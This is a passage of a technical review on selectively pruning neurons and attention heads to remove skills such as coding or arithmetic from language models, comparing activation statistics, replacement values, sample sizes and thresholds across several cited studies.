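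Bair and colleagues looked for the attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They disabled about 2 per cent of the heads in each of 100 runs, arranged so that each head was off about twice. Choosing five heads one at a time, with a test of every head at each step, would take 5,120 runs. In one comparison, removing the heads found by that longer search lowered accuracy by 55 points, while removing those found from the 100 runs lowered it by 48.

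Disabling the top five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 40.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 60.5 in Qwen-2.5-7B across repeated searches. The average score on four general benchmarks fell by only one point in each model. Disabling five random heads lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy by about six points. Replacing the chosen heads' outputs with their means lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, so the effect does not depend on zeroing them. Results for code varied more between models. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accuracy fell by 11.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 35 to 49 points in three Qwen models.

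These heads are necessary for the skill but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task's heads and disabled most of the others, the model performed poorly. They also had to exclude a few "universal" heads that the search sometimes returned. Disabling one of these in Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics scores by 81 points and general benchmark scores by 38. The method's selectivity therefore depends partly on checking other tasks.

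The method did less well on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues could not find heads whose removal greatly reduced the score. In two smaller Llama models, disabling a single head reduced scores to near chance on WMDP, but also on MMLU, a general knowledge test with a very similar multiple-choice format. They suggest that the head helps the models handle the format. A researcher who looked only at WMDP could have wrongly concluded that the model had lost its hazardous knowledge.

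### Why the two results on heads differ

The most likely reason is that Pochinkov and Schoots averaged activations, while Bair and colleagues measured the effect of disabling heads. Two heads account for most of the performance Llama-3.1-8B loses on GSM8K when heads are disabled. Earlier research on arithmetic found that one of them attends mostly to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Such a head could be as active on general text as on arithmetic, giving it a ratio near 1, and still be essential for arithmetic.

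How each study measures a skill also matters. Next-token accuracy counts each token separately, whereas a single mistake can make a written solution wrong. If a solution needs 100 correct tokens and errors are independent, lowering accuracy per token from 99.9 to 99 per cent lowers the share of correct solutions from 90 to 37 per cent. The difference in measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the same heads also lowered scores by 60 points on a set of arithmetic questions that the model answers by assigning probabilities to possible answers rather than writing a solution.

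The models and tasks also differ. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove coding ability from OPT, Galactica and Pythia. Bair and colleagues used newer models trained to follow instructions, and the largest losses in general-purpose skills they report are in mathematics. Ranking the attention heads of one model by both methods, for both tasks, would show how much the criterion itself contributes to the difference in results.

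Measuring effects directly would be harder for individual neurons than for attention heads. In theory, the number of runs compressed sensing needs grows roughly in proportion to k · log(N/k), where k is the number of units that matter and N is the total. This expression is about 27 for five of 1,024 heads, but would be about 15,600 for a skill that depended on 2 per cent of 200,000 feed-forward neurons. That is fewer runs than testing every neuron separately, but far more than the single pass over each dataset that activation statistics require.

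## How non-Gaussian and multimodal activations mislead the criteria

A single number summarises a neuron's activations on a dataset well if they form one symmetrical peak at zero and only the width of the peak differs between datasets. If the peak is twice as wide on code as on general text, the mean absolute activation (abs), root mean square (rms) and standard deviation (std) all give a ratio of 2. But some neurons' activations peak away from zero or have two peaks. The statistics may then give different ratios, or may all fail to show that a neuron behaves quite differently on the two datasets.

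### The shapes of activation distributions

Two standard curves help to describe the shapes that researchers have measured:

normal (Gaussian): p(z) ∝ exp(−z² / 2σ²)

double exponential (Laplace): p(z) ∝ exp(−|z| / b)

The double exponential distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. A value more than four standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 16,000 draws from a normal distribution, but about once in 290 from a double exponential.

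Pochinkov and Schoots report that feed-forward activations have a large spike around zero. Most pre-out neurons in attention also have a sharp spike there, often with a heavy tail or a second peak. In his early experiments, Pochinkov found that the activations of most attention neurons roughly followed a double exponential distribution around zero. Some looked more like a normal distribution around another value, and others fell in between.

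One of the exceptions is pre-out neuron 240 in layer 2 of OPT-125M, whose activation distribution has two peaks. Pochinkov and colleagues plotted another such neuron in RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. That neuron's distribution also has two peaks, neither of them at zero. Both papers treat such neurons as a minority, but neither counts them.

Measurements on newer models give similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the activations of gated feed-forward neurons have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. For one neuron in layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, a mixture of double exponentials fitted the activations better than a normal distribution did. In multimodal models, which process both images and text, *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*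 (2025) reports that most neurons have a default activation of zero. The paper uses this to justify ranking neurons by mean absolute activation and activation frequency, but the justification does not apply to neurons with a nonzero default.

The shape also depends on where in the network activations are measured. *Expected Attention* (2025) examined the vectors that enter feed-forward blocks and found mostly single-peaked, roughly normal distributions with a few heavy-tailed outliers. Liu and colleagues had also found normal-looking distributions before the blocks, and double exponentials inside them. The measurement location probably explains why Haider and colleagues, who took their neurons from the vector that passes between layers, saw nearly normal distributions. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for a double exponential. Haider and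 colleagues report 3.9 for Llama on film reviews and 4.0 on encyclopedia entries.

Those curves describe one concept at a time. A forget set or retain set mixes many concepts, so the distribution of a neuron's activations on it is a weighted sum of many such curves. If two concepts are equally common and their curves are normal with the same width, the sum has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A neuron can therefore respond differently to two concepts and still show a single peak.

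### Unusual shapes and grammar

Neurons with unusual distributions can be very important. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied pre-activations, the inputs to a feed-forward block's activation function. They rescaled each neuron's pre-activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance to a normal distribution. This is the smallest average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because of the rescaling, it depends only on the distribution's shape, which rms and std do not measure.

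Kong and colleagues then took the neurons with the largest distances in every layer and raised their negative pre-activations to zero. Doing this to 2 per cent of the neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while Qwen3 8B required 5 per cent. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did far less damage. Matching the effect of altering 1 per cent of the unusual neurons required altering between 20 and 50 per cent of the neurons with distributions closest to normal, depending on the model.

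Altering the unusual neurons mainly damaged grammar. It caused large losses on grammar tests, while altering the ordinary neurons did not. On eight reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, altering 1 per cent of the unusual neurons raised Llama's error rate by about 4 percentage points on average. Altering the larger group of ordinary neurons, chosen to raise perplexity equally, raised it by about 11 points.

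These results weaken the assumption that an activation near zero has little effect. In the three models above, SiLU turns even a large negative pre-activation into a small number before the other factor multiplies it. Activations that are often small therefore had important effects. Kong and colleagues did not rank the same neurons by abs or rms, so their results don't show whether those statistics would have missed them. They also did not delete neurons outright.

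The shapes also differ between the models used in the early pruning research. In the second feed-forward block of OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, unusual neurons typically have their main peak below zero and a slightly uneven positive tail. ReLU turns the main peak into a spike at zero. In Pythia-1.4B, which uses GELU, the main peak is near zero and extra peaks lie in the negative region. GELU compresses these peaks without removing them.

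### A neuron with two peaks

Suppose a neuron's activation on the retain set is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, while on the forget set it is always 1. The neuron behaves differently on the two datasets, but its absolute value is always 1, so abs, rms and the root-absolute activation (sqrt) all give a ratio of 1. The standard deviation is 0 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, which gives a ratio of 0. A ranking by std would therefore put this neuron among the last to delete.

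Measuring spread around the retain mean does not help here, although it does for neurons whose mean shifts between datasets. The retain mean is 0, so the typical distance from it is 1 on both sets. If we measure distance from a peak instead, the result depends on which peak we choose. The table shows the rms change from fixing the neuron at each of three values.

| Replacement value | Change on forget set | Change on retain set | Ratio |
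|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |

Fixing the neuron at −1 disturbs the forget set somewhat more than the retain set. Fixing it at 1 damages only the retain set, the opposite of what the researcher wants. Since the two retain peaks are equally high, a program that selects the most common value would pick between them based on chance differences in the sample.

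No other constant gives a ratio above 1.41. With a replacement value c, the square of the ratio is

(1 − c)² / (1 + c²)

which is largest at c = −1, where it equals 2. The statistics are thus missing a real difference, but not a very useful one, because general text also needs the neuron to be at 1 half the time.

The error matters more when the peaks are unequal. Suppose the neuron is at 1 on only 1 per cent of retain-set tokens and at −1 on the rest. Its ratio is still 1 by abs, rms and sqrt. Yet fixing it at −1 would change its activation by 2 on every forget-set token and leave it unchanged on 99 per cent of retain-set tokens, so the ratio of rms changes would be 10. Measuring distance from the retain mean would also identify the neuron, because that mean, −0.98, is almost at the main peak. The mean is a poor reference point only when neither peak dominates.

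Pochinkov and Schoots left out activation frequency for attention neurons, but it does reflect the difference in the example with equal peaks. There, the activation is positive on all forget-set tokens and half of retain-set tokens, a ratio of 2. If the forget-set value were always −1 instead, the ratio would be 0, even though the neuron would be equally distinctive.

### Positive and negative activations with different meanings

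Gated neurons can raise a similar problem even when their activations have a single peak at zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that large positive and large negative activations are about equally common and occur on different inputs. The activation is strongly positive when the input points along w_gate + w_up and strongly negative when it points along w_gate − w_up. These directions are roughly perpendicular, so they treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign.

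Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 3 on one code token in ten, −3 on one general-text token in ten, and zero otherwise. Its abs, rms and std are the same on both datasets, so its ratio is 1. That ratio is appropriate for deciding whether to delete the neuron, because deletion would remove both functions. But a researcher could remove only the code function by capping the activation at zero, much as range-based intervention acts on part of a neuron's range.

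An average that keeps the sign would separate the two datasets here, since it is 0.3 on code and −0.3 on general text. Shabalin and Piotrowski split each neuron by sign, then use the difference between such averages to choose neurons for 113 classification tasks, such as detecting the sentiment or language of a text. A classifier that used only the single chosen neuron had an average AUC above 0.8 in all eight models tested. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The reported AUC is somewhat inflated because they picked the best layer for each task by its test score. A high AUC also shows only that a neuron can indicate what kind of text is present, and a network may not need that neuron to process the text.

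### A neuron centred away from zero

Now suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 on both datasets, around a mean of 1.0 on the retain set and 1.1 on the forget set. The ratio is 1.10 by abs and by rms, 1.05 by sqrt and 1.00 by std. Measured by rms distance from the retain mean, it is

√(0.1² + 0.1²) / 0.1 = 1.41

The shift is as large as the neuron's own spread, so someone who saw a single activation could guess which dataset it came from correctly 69 per cent of the time. The std score doesn't reflect the shift, as before, and the abs score changes only slightly because 0.1 is small compared with 1.0. If the same shift took the mean from 0 to 0.1, the ratio would be 1.46 by abs and 1.41 by rms. The abs score therefore depends heavily on where the neuron is centred, even for the same shift between datasets.

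When neurons are deleted by zeroing, the lower score is accurate. Fixing the neuron centred near 1 at its retain mean, instead of zeroing it, would cause rms changes of 0.14 on code and 0.1 on general text. This is a little more selective than zeroing and much less disruptive on both sets, so removing a skill this way would take many such neurons.

Abs can still rank this neuron too high. Its ratio of 1.10 places it above a neuron centred at zero whose activations are 5 per cent larger on code. If the second neuron's typical activation is 0.1, deleting it would disturb general text about a tenth as much as deleting the first. A researcher would reach ratios this close to 1 only after pruning many neurons, but the difference in disturbance could then determine how much general ability survives.

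### What running averages cannot show

Pochinkov and Schoots keep only running averages, which cannot distinguish between distributions with the same averages. For example, a neuron that is always at 1, one that alternates between −1 and 1, and one that is at 2 half the time and at 0 otherwise all have a mean absolute activation (abs) of 1. Pochinkov noted in his early experiments that once the program has kept only summaries such as the mean and standard deviation, nobody can tell which neurons' distributions had two peaks.

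Comparing several summary statistics can partly reveal when a neuron's activations are non-Gaussian or multimodal. The rms is 1.41 times the abs for a double exponential distribution centered on zero, 1.25 times for a normal distribution centered on zero, and equal to the abs for a neuron that alternates between −1 and 1. A neuron fixed at 1 also has equal rms and abs, but its standard deviation is zero rather than 1.

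A program can also compute kurtosis from running sums. Kurtosis has its lowest possible value, 1, when the distribution has two equal peaks, but it does not help detect them when they are unequal. A neuron that outputs −1 on 99 per cent of tokens and 1 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, which looks like an extremely heavy tail.

A histogram, which counts how many activations fall into each bin of their range, would show the peaks directly. OPT-1.3B has 24 layers with 8,192 feed-forward neurons each, or about 197,000 in total. With 100 bins per neuron and four bytes per count, histograms for two datasets would take about 157 megabytes. Keeping one running average per neuron for each dataset takes 1.6 megabytes in total, while storing every activation for 100,000 tokens in 16-bit form would take about 39 gigabytes per dataset. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 1.33 million feed-forward neurons,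 the histograms would take about 1.1 gigabytes.

Memory is therefore not a serious obstacle. Choosing the bins before seeing the data is harder. If 100 bins cover the range from −5 to 5, each is 0.1 wide, and a neuron that stays between −0.1 and 0.1 falls into two of them, which would hide almost any shape. If the 100 bins were narrow enough for that neuron, they would not reach the tails of others. A researcher could first run the model once to find each neuron's spread, then scale the bins to it in a second run, but this doubles the computation and has to be repeated after every round of pruning. Sorting each activation into a bin is also slower than adding it to a sum. Pochinkov and colleagues list finding peaks more efficiently in larger models as future work.

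### Why KL divergence fails as a score

With the full distributions, one could score each neuron by how much they differ. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the distribution on the forget set and q the distribution on the retain set, it is

D(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x)) dx

KL divergence is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as p puts more weight where q has little. It detects both kinds of neuron that abs and std handle badly. It is log 2, or 0.69, for the neuron with two equal peaks and 0.5 for the neuron whose mean shifts from 1.0 to 1.1.

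Pochinkov and Schoots considered using it and decided against it, mainly because it does not indicate which dataset the neuron serves. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the divergence is

log(σ_q / σ_p) + σ_p² / (2σ_q²) − 1/2

Suppose one neuron's activations are spread twice as widely on code as on general text, giving a KL divergence of 0.81. A second neuron's activations are spread ten times as widely on general text as on code, giving a divergence of 1.81. Ranking neurons by KL divergence would put the second first for deletion, although it mainly contributes to abilities the researcher wants to keep. The code-to-general ratio of standard deviations ranks them correctly, with 2 for the first neuron and 0.1 for the second. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence changes the numbers but still doesn't show which distribution is wider.

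They also object that KL divergence takes a lot of computation and is hard to estimate when distributions have irregular shapes. For example, if a histogram bin holds three forget-set activations and no retain-set activations, the formula divides by zero and the estimate becomes infinite. Adding a small count to every bin avoids this, but the result then depends on the count added, especially in the tails, where data are scarce.

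The Wasserstein distance handles empty bins better because it measures how far values must move. For the neuron with two equal peaks, the distance computed directly between the forget and retain distributions is 1, since half the retain values would have to move by 2. It also lacks a direction, so either measure would work better as a filter for neurons that behave differently on the two datasets, with another statistic to decide which dataset each neuron matters more for.

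### Zero, mean and resampled values

Non-Gaussian activation distributions affect both which neurons a researcher selects and what happens when the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with a constant. The neuron that alternates between −1 and 1 on the retain set has a mean of 0, a value it never takes. Setting it to its mean is therefore the same as setting it to zero, and gives later layers an input they never received from this neuron during normal use.

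*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's activation can do harm. "Deletion" removes the information the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put later activations into a state that never arose in training. Any constant removes all the information, so differences in harm between constants come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that raises the loss least, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

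They tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss 11.1 per cent as much as zero did, 33.0 per cent as much as the mean did, and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling did. Resampling replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input.

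The replacement value also changed which components looked important. For reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation of component importance with this reference was 0.59 for zero, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the best constant, so a drop in performance after zeroing is an unreliable sign that the model needed a component's information. In skill removal, some of the lost accuracy on the forget set may also come from misleading replacement values rather than from losing the information the neurons carried.

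*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that replacing whole heads and feed-forward blocks with zero did more damage than replacing them with their mean. With zeros, the method had to keep more components to maintain performance. The proposed explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their usual range.

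The advantage of the mean may be smaller for broad skills. Sentences built from one template produce similar activations, so their mean preserves much of what a component normally adds, while the mean over the Pile averages across very different texts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead averages over altered versions of the task's prompts, so "mean ablation" can refer to very different replacement values.

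Resampling avoids values that a neuron never takes, but it makes larger changes. If the replacement is a random draw from the neuron's own activations on the same dataset, the average squared change is 2σ², twice the change from using the mean. The drawn value may also be inconsistent with the other neurons' activations on that input.

### Replacing activations with their most common value

Pochinkov and colleagues proposed a further option in 2024, which they call peak ablation. They sort a neuron's activations on a dataset into bins of width ε, find the fullest bin and fix the neuron at its midpoint:

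c = y_max + ε/2

where y_max is the lower edge of that bin. The proposal assumes that each neuron has a default activation and that a constant further from this default adds more noise for later layers.

Fixing a neuron at its mean activation minimizes the average squared change, while fixing it at the peak of its distribution leaves as many tokens as possible almost unchanged. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on 90 per cent of tokens and 15 on the rest, so its mean is 6. Fixing it at 6 changes the activation by 1 on most tokens and by 9 on the rest, whereas fixing it at 5 changes it by 10 on one token in ten and leaves the others unchanged. The peak is better if later layers are sensitive to small errors on every token, and the mean is better if a few large errors do most of the harm.

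Pochinkov and colleagues compared the methods on OPT-1.3B, Mistral 7B, RoBERTa Large and a vision transformer, ViT-Base. They measured accuracy and loss on 100,000 tokens of the Pile for the language models and on 1,000 ImageNet images for the vision transformer. They replaced only pre-out neurons, selecting another 10 per cent at random each time until they had replaced them all, and repeated this with three random seeds. For resampling, they took the language models' activations from strings of random characters, random tokens and text generated by OPT, and the vision transformer's from random pixels.

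The table gives accuracy in per cent. The resampling column shows the range across the different kinds of random input.

| Model and share replaced | Unpruned | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 50% | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT-Base, 50% | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, 90% | 55.1 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 11.1 | 5.6–7.4 |
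| Mistral 7B, 90% | 60.1 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 1.0–7.4 |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 2.3–7.6 |

Replacing activations with their peak value worked best in Mistral and OPT, with the mean second. In Mistral, zeroing half the attention neurons lowered performance by 12.0 percentage points, and using the peak instead made the drop 3.3 points smaller. With half of OPT's attention neurons replaced, the loss rose from 2.24 to 2.93 with the peak, 3.09 with the mean and 3.19 with zero. These differences are modest because most attention neurons have a symmetrical peak at zero, which makes the three constants nearly equal, so only the minority with other shapes can produce a gap.

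In the vision transformer, the differences between the three constants were well within the variation between random seeds. In RoBERTa, the peak's small lead at 50 per cent was about the size of that variation. At 90 per cent, zero kept almost twice as much accuracy as the peak, but Pochinkov and colleagues describe the results beyond 75 per cent as noisy, and the model was nearly useless by then. They also write that resampling from random tokens did best overall in RoBERTa at this stage, in both accuracy and loss. In their figures for 90 per cent, it did best only in loss, at 11.3 compared with 13.0 for zero.

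Resampling did worst in most cases, perhaps partly because random characters and random tokens differ so much from ordinary text that they produce unusual activations.

This experiment tests the replacement value, not the choice of neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues picked neurons at random and measured performance on one dataset at a time, so their results cannot show whether distance from the peak is a good importance statistic or whether using the peak as the replacement value makes skill removal more selective. A less damaging replacement value should help preserve performance on the retain set, but it may also preserve performance on the forget set. The choice of dataset for finding the peak would also matter, because a neuron fixed at its most common value on code might still contribute to performance on code.

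### The failed mean-offset trial

Pochinkov and Schoots did test a different replacement value in selective removal itself. As mentioned earlier, they tried to restore the retain-set means of deleted neurons through the output bias, but this did not work well.

They describe the trial only briefly, referring to pre-out neurons in the text but to feed-forward neurons, pruned 2 per cent at a time, in the graph's caption. They also tried the correction when removing whole attention heads, again without success. In Pochinkov's earlier tests on Galactica-1.3B, attention pruning with the correction was about as unselective as removing whole heads.

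The failure is surprising given how much the same correction helped Berisha and colleagues and An and colleagues when they pruned for efficiency. One explanation is that any reduction in damage helps when pruning for efficiency, whereas selective removal needs damage on one dataset only. If a neuron's mean is similar on code and general text, restoring it reduces the damage to both, so some of the coding ability that the researcher meant to remove survives. Two-peaked neurons are a less likely explanation. Their mean may be a value they rarely take, but they are a minority, and in the peak experiments, setting randomly chosen attention neurons in OPT-1.3B to their mean worked slightly better than setting them to zero.

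## How the criteria compare when they rank neurons for two datasets

A score that compares a neuron's importance on the forget and retain sets can rank neurons badly even when both importance values are accurate, as these three neurons show.

| Neuron | Forget set | Retain set | Ratio | Ratio with ε = 0.01 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.0019 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.92 | 1.5 |
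| C | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 |

The plain ratio puts A first, although deleting A would change almost nothing on either dataset. Subtraction puts C first because C's activations are large, although deleting C would disturb the retain set almost as much as the forget set. Adding 0.01 to the ratio's denominator puts B first, which is probably what the researcher wants.

The constant helps only if its size suits the activations. In a layer where a neuron averages 0.005 on the forget set and 0.0005 on the retain set, adding the same 0.01 to the denominator reduces the ratio from 10 to 0.48. In a layer where activations average 50, it has almost no effect. An and colleagues found that their importance scores varied greatly in size between layers and between attention and feed-forward blocks, so one constant is unlikely to suit a whole network.

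Adding a constant ε to the denominator also affects the statistics unequally. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, its mean absolute activation (abs) is 0.0001 and its root mean square (rms) is 0.01. An ε of 0.01 makes the abs denominator about 100 times larger but only doubles the rms denominator. Unless ε is negligible, a comparison of abs and rms therefore partly reflects how ε changes the scores of rarely active neurons.

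### The standardised difference

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* uses a difference but divides it by the neuron's own spread:

S_n = (μ_target,n − μ_distractor,n) / (σ_n + ε)

Here μ_target,n is neuron n's mean absolute activation on prompts for the target task, and μ_distractor,n is its mean absolute activation on unrelated prompts. σ_n is the standard deviation over all the prompts combined, and ε is 0.000001. A positive score means the neuron is more active on the target task. The paper mainly uses the score to decide which neurons to keep, so it deletes those with the lowest scores.

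The paper points out a weakness of this score. A neuron that averages 0.5 on the target and 0.8 on the distractors has a difference of −0.3, and so does one that averages 0.1 and 0.4. If their spreads are equal, they get the same score, although the first is five times as active on the target. A neuron that averages 0.6 and 0.9 may even score lower than one that averages 0.2 and 0.4, and so be deleted sooner, although it is three times as active on the target. Dividing the target average by the distractor average would avoid both errors, since the more active neuron would score higher in each pair, with 0.63 against 0.25 in the first and 0.67 against 0.5 in the second.

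The same flaw affects skill removal. Suppose one neuron averages 0.8 on the forget set and 0.5 on the retain set, while another averages 0.4 and 0.1. The difference is 0.3 for both, but deleting the first neuron affects the forget set only twice as much as deleting the second, and the retain set five times as much.

Dividing by the spread does not solve the problem of faint neurons, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged as long as ε is negligible. In the paper's data, a third of the prompts belong to the target task. If w is the neuron's standard deviation within each group of prompts, assumed equal in both, then

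σ² = w² + (2/9)(μ_target − μ_distractor)²

The score therefore cannot exceed 3/√2, or about 2.12, however far apart the means are. Neuron A, with a w of 0.0001, scores 2.11, close to the maximum, while neuron B, with a w of 1, scores 1.22. Like the plain ratio, the standardised difference wrongly ranks A above B. It measures how reliably a neuron's activity distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, which may have little to do with how much the skill depends on the neuron.

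### Averaging over prompts

The standard deviation in this score measures variation between prompts, not between tokens. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* first averages each neuron's absolute activation over the tokens of a prompt, then calculates the means and standard deviation from those averages. The paper calls this a practical compromise that saves memory and processing.

Averaging over prompts gives every prompt equal weight, whatever its length. Suppose a neuron averages 1.0 on a 20-token prompt and 0.1 on a 980-token prompt. Its average is 0.55 over prompts but 0.12 over tokens. Pochinkov and Schoots average over tokens, so the two methods could rank the same neurons differently even if they used the same scoring formula.

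The score also favours neurons that are active in every target prompt. Suppose two neurons are silent on the distractors and both average 0.1 across the target prompts. One that averages 0.1 on every target prompt scores 2.12, while one that averages 1 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest scores only 0.56. The second neuron might still be essential to the programs that need a particular technique, such as recursion. A ratio of the overall averages would treat the two neurons alike.

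Averaging also hides how activity is spread within a prompt. If every prompt follows the same pattern, a neuron that fires rarely but strongly gets the same score as one that is weakly active throughout and has the same average.

### How large a sample the ranking needs

Neurons that are rarely active need large samples. Suppose a neuron has an activation of fixed size on a share p of tokens and is at zero otherwise. With N independent tokens, the typical relative error in its mean absolute activation is

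√((1 − p) / (pN))

With 100,000 tokens, the relative standard error of a neuron's estimated activation frequency is about 3 per cent if the neuron is active on one token in 100, and 32 per cent if it is active on one in 10,000. With only 1,000 tokens, the error is 31 per cent even for the more active neuron. This helps explain why Pochinkov and Schoots found that larger samples made pruning more targeted.

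Errors on the retain set do the most harm, because the retain-set figure is in the denominator. Suppose neurons are scored by activation frequency with an ε of 0.000001. A neuron that is active on 50 of 100,000 forget-set tokens and on none of 100,000 retain-set tokens scores 500. If it is active on just one retain-set token, its score falls to 45. Selecting the highest of nearly 200,000 scores makes the problem worse, because the top neurons will include many that matter more on the retain set than the sample suggests.

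The true errors are larger than the formula gives because tokens from the same text are not independent. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per text, a sample of 100,000 tokens could come from as few as 100 texts. If one text in a hundred is about chess, there is a 37 per cent chance that a sample of 100 contains none. A neuron used for chess but also slightly active on code would then look like a coding neuron, and testing the pruned model on the same sample would not reveal the damage. Taking shorter extracts from more texts would reduce this risk without requiring more tokens.

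*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* uses 800 prompts for the target task and 800 for each of two distractor tasks, question answering and dialogue. With this many prompts, a neuron with no real selectivity would typically score about 0.04 above or below zero by chance. This noise is small enough that strongly selective neurons can still be identified. But when a researcher removes a large share of the network, the cut-off may fall where many neurons have similar scores, so some neurons would be removed or kept by chance.

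### One threshold for the network or one for each layer

After scoring the neurons, a researcher can rank them all together or within each layer. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* ranks them together and deletes the highest-scoring share, regardless of layer. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* deletes the same share of every layer. Its main text describes the threshold as identical across layers, but its appendix defines a separate threshold for each. The appendix must be right, because deleting the same share from layers with different scores requires different thresholds.

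Deleting the same share of neurons from every layer keeps the layers the same width, which suits graphics hardware, but it can remove useful neurons from the middle layers while sparing less useful ones in the early layers. In both the mathematics and coding models in the paper, most neurons in the early layers were more active on the distractors, while those in the middle layers tended to be more active on the target task. When the aim is to remove a skill, equal shares can likewise delete ordinary neurons from a layer that has no specialised ones.

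A single threshold avoids this mistake if scores are comparable across layers. To make them comparable, An and colleagues subtract each layer's mean score and divide by the layer's standard deviation. This suits scores that grow with the size of the activations, but it could give misleading rankings for ratios. If the ratios in one layer run from 0.9 to 1.1 and those in another run from 0.1 to 10, a neuron with a ratio of 1.1 in the first layer could, after standardisation, rank as high as a much more specialised neuron in the second.

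Ratios need less adjustment because each neuron's scale cancels out, but a single threshold can concentrate the deletions in a few layers. In Pochinkov's early experiments, the ratios for attention neurons suggested that early layers were more general and later layers more specific to code or general text, so a single threshold would delete more neurons from the later layers. That may be the right choice, but statistics computed one neuron at a time cannot show how many deletions a layer can withstand.

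### Testing the statistics on the same models

Pochinkov and Schoots compared the statistics most directly. They tested abs, rms and standard deviation (std), plus activation frequency for feed-forward neurons only, on OPT-1.3B, Galactica-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B and RoBERTa-355M. They pruned feed-forward and attention neurons separately and compared the statistics by the largest gap each produced between the accuracy drop on code and the drop on the Pile.

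The choice of statistic hardly mattered for OPT's feed-forward neurons but made a big difference for Galactica's. Overall, abs seemed the most reliable for feed-forward and attention neurons together.

The choice of statistic may have mattered so little in OPT because its neurons use ReLU. If neurons are usually at zero and differ between the datasets only in how often they are active, their rms and std ratios are close to the square root of their frequency and abs ratios. Taking the square root preserves the order of positive numbers, so all four statistics would rank such neurons almost identically. They can disagree only when how strongly a neuron activates also differs between the datasets, or when it is active much of the time.

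Galactica uses GELU and has no biases that could lower its activations. In Pochinkov's early experiments, its feed-forward scores were spread more widely than OPT's, and he suspected that the missing biases caused this. The statistics could differ more for neurons that are at zero less often. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two models also differ in their training data.

His early experiments on attention neurons also found that abs and the root-absolute activation (sqrt) worked about equally well, and both worked much better than std. He noted that choosing the wrong neurons could be almost as bad as choosing at random.

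Std could be weak because it leaves out the mean or because squaring gives outliers more influence. Testing rms could separate these explanations, because rms also squares the activations but includes the mean. Only the 2024 comparison included rms. Pochinkov and Schoots present its results as bar charts without a table of values, and they do not discuss how rms compared with std.

Both sets of results favour abs, but they are not independent, because they share a researcher, two families of models and the same kinds of data. Pochinkov and Schoots also chose abs partly because it did well at separating code from the Pile, then used it to report how well their method separates the two. None of the four models in the 2024 comparison has the gated neurons common in current language models. All of these tests used a ratio, so they cannot show which statistic would work best in a standardised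 difference.

### Reversing the task

Pochinkov and Schoots also reversed the task on OPT, Galactica and Pythia, removing general text and keeping code. Abs was no longer the best statistic for feed-forward neurons, and some of the statistics for attention did worse than random deletion. They still judged abs the most consistent overall.

Ignoring ε, reversing the task inverts each neuron's ratio, so a neuron that scores 4 when code is the forget set scores 0.25 when general text is. The researcher therefore deletes neurons from the opposite end of the same ranking. The result of the reversed task suggests that a statistic can be good at identifying neurons that support code but poor at identifying neurons that can be removed without harming performance on code.

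The datasets may be part of the reason. Code contains comments in ordinary English, so some neurons used for general text also help predict code. Pochinkov suggested this after finding that attempts to keep only coding ability seemed to reach a limit. He also found that most attention neurons in Galactica were more active on code than on the Pile. Few of them would then be clearly more active on general text, so the highest scores in the reversed task might reflect noise or small differences.

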